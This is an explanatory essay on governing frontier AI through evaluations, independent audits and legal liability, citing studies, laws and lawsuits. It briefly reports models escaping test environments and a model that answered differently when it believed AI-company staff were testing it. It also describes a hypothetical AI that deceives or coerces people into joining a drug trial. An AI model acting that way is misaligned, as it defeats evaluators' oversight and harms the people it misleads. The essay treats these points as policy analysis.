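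Gebru and Émile Torres went further in 2024. They coined the label TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, among them transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority). They trace these movements back to eugenics and argue that they drive the race to build human-level AI. The origin of an idea doesn't show that it is false, so this history can't settle how large the risks are. Their engineering argument is a more serious problem for evaluators. Testers can check a product against a defined purpose and operating conditions. A system intended for any task in any setting has neither, so nobody can specify a complete safety test for it. Gebru and Torres would rather companies built narrower systems.

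In their 2025 book "The AI Con", Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of AI doom and AI abundance as two versions of the same sales pitch, since both present AI as immensely powerful and nearly inevitable. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes the related complaint, on behalf of the global South, that wealthy countries attract investment in AI by talking of extinction and end up "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

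Three claims recur in these texts, and any one could be true without the others: that the extreme risks are speculative, that talking about them benefits companies, and that focusing on them takes attention and money away from present harms.

A 2023 *Nature* editorial made the claim about speculation when it urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, notes that the question had by then reached the White House and Downing Street. The critics are right that the evidence differs in kind from evidence of a biased hiring tool, because nobody can observe an extinction in advance. But a small or uncertain chance of an enormous loss can still justify precautions. Some of what was speculative in 2023 has also since happened, including the escapes from test environments described earlier, though these are far less serious than extinction.

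It is harder to establish whether talk of extinction serves companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps and questions each one. One step holds that warnings of extinction increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did bring in money, critics would still have to show that the extra investment distracted people from present harms. Companies do have a motive, given Leicht's point that alarming test results serve as publicity, but the warnings could still be correct.

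### What developers report about present harms

The claim about attention and money is the easiest of the three to check. Reuel and colleagues provide the best evidence of neglect. Between July and October 2025 they collected 186 reports that developers, mostly companies, had published when releasing models. They also collected 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven types of social impact. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

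| Type of impact | Release reports with no evaluation | Third-party results found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data and moderation staff | 92% | 0 |

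Developers' own reporting scored 0.77 on average and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. The gap overstates how much more careful the third parties were. The researchers searched for outside studies by type of impact, so a study of bias was not marked down for ignoring carbon emissions, while a developer's report got a zero for everything it left out. The figures in the table are more informative than these averages. Outsiders can test a model for stereotypes, but only the developer knows how much electricity training used, or how many people labelled the data and in which countries. The researchers found no third-party results on working conditions, where outsiders most need the developer's help.

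Reporting has also declined in some areas. Meta published detailed bias results for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for the latest one in the study. Reporting on environmental impact fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. Scores for bias reporting recovered in the last quarter studied, but that quarter covers only 11 models.

The ten interviews suggest causes for the fall other than the wave of concern about extinction that began in the same year. One developer said of bias that "given the current political climate" it was something "we downplay". Another called the environment a "touchy subject" on which companies stay silent to avoid looking bad. Others mentioned a lack of good methods or staff. Sensitive content got the most attention, apparently because offensive output embarrasses companies and their customers. The researchers left out joint reports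 with METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute, whose tests cover subjects such as biological weapons, so their data can't show whether work on extreme risks replaced work on social ones. The study also measures only whether developers reported evaluations, not their quality.

### Do extreme risks crowd out present ones?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on the public. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they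 also rated how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

Stories about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group rated as more likely than catastrophe. In the second study, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would expect, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

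This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at the most dramatic threat. But participants answered immediately after reading five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for years. And the ethics critics were mainly worried about institutions. A ministry may move staff to biological weapons risks, or a foundation may change its grants, even if voters stay just as concerned about discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this debate and likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

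Institutions' actions have been mixed. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued at the height of the concern about extinction, still covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Funding for the critics' own work also continued. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's research institute $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring and sets requirements for systems used in hiring, education and policing, as Fry describes.

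The claim that attention to extreme risks displaces attention to present harms looks weak for public opinion and for philanthropy in 2023, but stronger for the public bodies that test frontier models. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were about extreme risks. The organisers explained that existing national and international processes were better suited to the other harms, which is reasonable if those processes address them. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But a change in political fashion, rather than fear of extinction, may have displaced these concerns.

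The timing of tests also matters. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report that found that far more resources and attention still go to assessing AI systems before release than to monitoring them afterwards. Monitoring methods are at an early stage, and experts don't yet share a vocabulary for them. A laboratory test can show that a model knows how to make a toxin, but nobody can find out before release how many tenants a landlord's screening software will wrongly reject. Governance that focuses on testing before release will therefore tend to miss many social harms, even if nobody involved considers them unimportant. It also works poorly for extreme risks, because testers need to know whether their predictions came true.

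### Would the same powers serve both sides?

Many people who worry about extreme risks think the quarrel is unnecessary. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes this case in its title. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests that the harms AI already does to societies could make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle, so reducing them would serve both camps. In a University of Zurich news release about the experiments, Gilardi said that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

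There is also a practical argument for an alliance. An evaluator looking for hidden hacking ability and a researcher looking for racial bias both need access to the model, information that only the company holds, the freedom to publish and someone with the power to act on what they find. The reply to the pause letter called for disclosure in 2023, and METR and Apollo have since had to negotiate for it.

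The critics answer that giving evaluators the same powers doesn't ensure that they investigate the same risks. Whoever writes the access agreement also decides what evaluators examine, and an evaluator permitted to look for sabotage has no reason to ask what the company pays the people who label its data. Lazar and Nelson's question would still need an answer even if every company gave evaluators access. The laws now in force partly support the critics. SB 53 is concerned with catastrophic risk, so a company can comply in full without reporting anything about bias, energy use or working conditions.

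## Would independent audits or legal liability work better?

Companies still choose most of the tests that evaluation-based governance relies on. Independent audits and legal liability could both reduce that control. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm caused, could also cover harms that nobody thought to test for, though usually only after someone has suffered them.

### What would an auditor examine?

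*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for independent audits. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. According to The Decoder, its donors include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. The paper's nearly 50 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Many of the people arguing for audits might therefore carry them out or profit from them.

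The central proposal is to audit the whole company. Suppose an auditor finds that a public chatbot refuses to help hackers. That finding could be correct and still be misleading about the company if its engineers use a version with the safeguards off, or if a thief could copy the model's weights and run it without them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine computing hardware, where unexplained use could reveal an undisclosed training run, and governance, including who approves a release and whether staff cut corners. They would also audit social risks such as addiction and self-harm, which are some of the present harms that tests for extreme risks leave out.

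Since audits vary in depth, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What auditors can see | What they can establish | What they can still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system and a few internal documents, usually for some weeks | Whether standard tests reveal dangerous abilities or glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides |
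| AAL-2, moderate | Test logs, decision records, past incidents and some model internals, plus staff interviews, over months | Whether the company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; careful fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All models, and any system or decision they ask about, over several years | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
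| AAL-4, very high | Everything, continuously, with several separate teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They very roughly estimate costs of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing.

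The two levels that the paper recommends now can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but the auditor has to assume that the company isn't lying. Some other professions wouldn't call AAL-1 an audit. Having to assume the company isn't lying limits how far audits can currently answer the charge that companies grade themselves, which is partly about companies' incentive to mislead.

### Who would qualify as an auditor?

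The White House accord does not specify who qualifies as an evaluator or what counts as independent. Desai, whose firm sells AI assessments, gives the example of an evaluator that helped design the controls it now reviews. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and a customer reading the reports might not be able to tell the difference.

Some evaluators have drafted their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that these conditions cover access to the model, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company, and should be free to choose their own methods.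 AEF-1 helps evaluators negotiate contracts, but it doesn't oblige a company to hire an evaluator who insists on it.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's head, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices US stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, but it can fine them or bar them from the business, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. AI companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) adds that the companies would fund the body and that its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community.

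The White House considered a version of this, but the draft order failed to win enough support within the administration (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then went ahead without government oversight. They hope to launch a body by early 2027 that would set standards for testing and incident reports and certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke the rules.

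Without a public supervisor, the plan lacks the part of the FINRA model that keeps the industry from controlling its own watchdog. The companies that AEF-1 would restrain could use a body they created to decide who may audit them. Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but argues that they can't replace public oversight (Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*). The plan also partly supports the charge that incumbents use safety rules against rivals. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports fears that the body could become a barrier to entry and leave open-source developers with little say in the standards.

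Brundage and colleagues would prefer a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards need government approval. They base the idea on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. They want several governments to appoint the non-profit's board members, so that no single government can capture it, and they want many of those members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

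### A pollution experiment on who pays the auditor

Evidence from factories in Gujarat, India, suggests that who pays the auditor matters a lot. The state required certain polluting factories to get outside audits, and the factories chose and paid their auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories and published the results in 2013.

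For about half of the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers returned unannounced to some factories to repeat the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Auditors under the old system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

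Central payment would be the easiest of these changes to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. An evaluator would then depend less on any one company. But the forum's members are those same companies, so they would need to give someone else control of the money.

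Random assignment works less well with only half a dozen companies and a handful of auditors, because each auditor would soon have worked for the others' clients. It could also send a biological weapons specialist to audit network security. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician quoted by Krywko, says he has audited about 30 AI companies and argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team.

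Back-checks would be harder to interpret for AI than for pollution. Engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings and can compare them with a legal limit, but honest AI testers can get very different scores from the same model, and there may be no agreed limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's code asks companies to model risks with "state of the art" methods, although experts don't agree on what those are. Models may also respond differently to different testers. Krywko reports that Transluce found slightly more cautious answers, on average, when a model believed it was talking to an AI company's employee.

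Auditors could still back-check simpler facts, such as whether the company ran a test, reported all the attempts and released the same model it tested. An AAL-2 audit is supposed to check roughly these facts. But factories in Gujarat also faced a regulator that could punish them for exceeding a legal limit. Most governments currently have no comparable limit to enforce if an AI auditor accurately reports that a model is dangerous.

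### Why an audit law can change little

A 2021 New York City law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

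The city's rules also cover only tools that replace human judgement or outweigh other factors in a decision, and employers decide whether theirs qualifies. When researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society checked 391 employers, they found 18 published audits. Some of the others may not have used such a tool, but outsiders could not tell. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

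The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites the law to warn that an audit requirement can be too narrow to change how employers behave. The centre, a digital rights group, supports well-designed outside assessment but cautions that a bad system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most or "do more to protect AI companies than people".

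The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, went further in its 2023 paper "Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits". It argued that audits treat harm as a technical flaw that a company can find and fix, so people skip the question of whether anyone should use the system at all. Even a completely unbiased face-recognition system, for example, could enable mass surveillance. AI Now also feared that audits would leave much of the work of proving harm to people with few resources, while large companies shaped the standards and used the results to reassure the public. It preferred firm legal limits on what companies may build and do.

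A defender of audits could reasonably reply that firm limits also need auditors to check whether companies obey them, but this does not answer AI Now's main complaint. New York required the measurement without deciding how much discrimination was too much, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing AI laws contain few substantive standards to audit companies against.

### Making companies pay for harm

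Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to supply the incentive that audit laws lack. In his 2024 paper "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence", he notes that most injury claims in the United States require proof of negligence, so the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, the company may take every recognised precaution, still cause harm, and owe nothing.

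Weil would apply strict liability to the development and use of certain advanced systems, as courts do for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. A company would pay for the harm its system caused even if it had been careful. It would therefore have a reason to look for precautions that no court or regulator had thought of, and to delay a model it couldn't make safe enough.

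Legal liability works less well for disasters too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected bill is only $10 million, so liability gives it little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

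Weil proposes adding punitive damages, payments beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that the company was running a risk of this kind. In one of his examples, an AI system can't honestly recruit enough people for a drug trial, so it deceives or coerces others into joining. The injured patients can sue, and what happened to them is also a warning that a more capable system might do something far worse. In the invented case above, if accidents like this happened once every ten years on average, punitive damages of about $9.9 billion for each would raise the developer's expected payments to match the expected harm. US law usually reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's proposal would change their purpose.

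The calculation depends heavily on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. If it were one in 1,000 instead, the same method would give about $99 billion, nearly everything the developer has. Jackson and colleagues found that experts haven't settled how to model these risks, which is as much a problem for juries as for auditors. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of more than nine times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional.

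Proving causation is another obstacle. A hacker may have used several models and might have succeeded without them, and the company holds many of the records that would show what its model contributed. New EU product-liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, address part of this problem. They cover software, including AI, and let courts order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a defect caused the harm unless the company rebuts this.

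To deal with insolvency, Weil would require developers to carry insurance in proportion to the harm their systems could do. Insurers would then have their own reasons to inspect companies and charge careless ones more. But Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm. They expect insurance to work better for ordinary accidents in the use of AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

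Courts are also slow. The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and the Supreme Court decided the punitive damages in 2008, cutting an award that had started at $5 billion to about $500 million. Weil can answer that companies adjust to the expected cost long before a judge rules. Established firms in stable industries do this, but a company that expects a rival to overtake it within months may care less about damages it might owe in ten years.

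Opponents of strict liability also argue that it could discourage useful systems along with dangerous ones. A developer would pay for all the harm its model does but collect only part of the benefit, since much of it goes to people who never pay the company.

### Lawsuits and bills

Lawsuits over present harms are already in court. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press reported in "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" that the states accuse the company of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children. They allege the chatbot fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases helped with suicide or violence or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

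A state that alleges deception can usually win without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death, but families who sue have a harder task. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI answered that he had shown signs of risk for years, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. Both kinds of suit can address harms that tests for extreme risks ignore, but they come after the injury, and a company couldn't learn how to prevent a biological attack from a finding about misleading claims to parents.

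Legislators have pursued both approaches. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously. A 2025 bill in Rhode Island would have introduced a form of strict liability close to Weil's, but it did not pass that year. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025 to protect developers from some claims if they published technical information, and in September Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed applying product-liability law to AI. Neither bill had passed by the end of that year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections.

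### Should passing an audit protect a company in court?

Audits can make liability work better. Courts can use an auditor's records to establish what a company knew, and insurers can use them to set premiums. Fear of a large judgment also gives companies a reason to pay for a thorough audit, but it can lead a company's lawyers to advise against one, because a bad report might become evidence against the company.

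A safe harbour, legal protection for a company that meets a stated condition, would remove some of that fear. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence against certain injury and property claims if a private body had certified their model. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has argued for this kind of bargain, thinks private bodies can update technical rules faster than legislatures and apply them more predictably than juries. Companies would also have a reason to accept stricter rules than the law requires.

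Certifiers could compete for customers by being lenient, and the protection could extend to harms they never examined. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Weil and Ball both co-wrote, takes no side on whether to offer such protection but warns against a broad shield in return for shallow audits. Brundage and colleagues think the case for protection is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that best practice could not have prevented. The level of assurance also matters, because a company that earned protection through an AAL-1 audit would have done so largely on the basis of its own claims.

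Auditors may also need some protection from lawsuits. They are usually much smaller than the companies they examine, and one lawsuit over an unwelcome finding could ruin them, so they might refuse to audit the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues support a narrow safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. They would design it so that a victim can always hold the developer, the auditor, or both liable.
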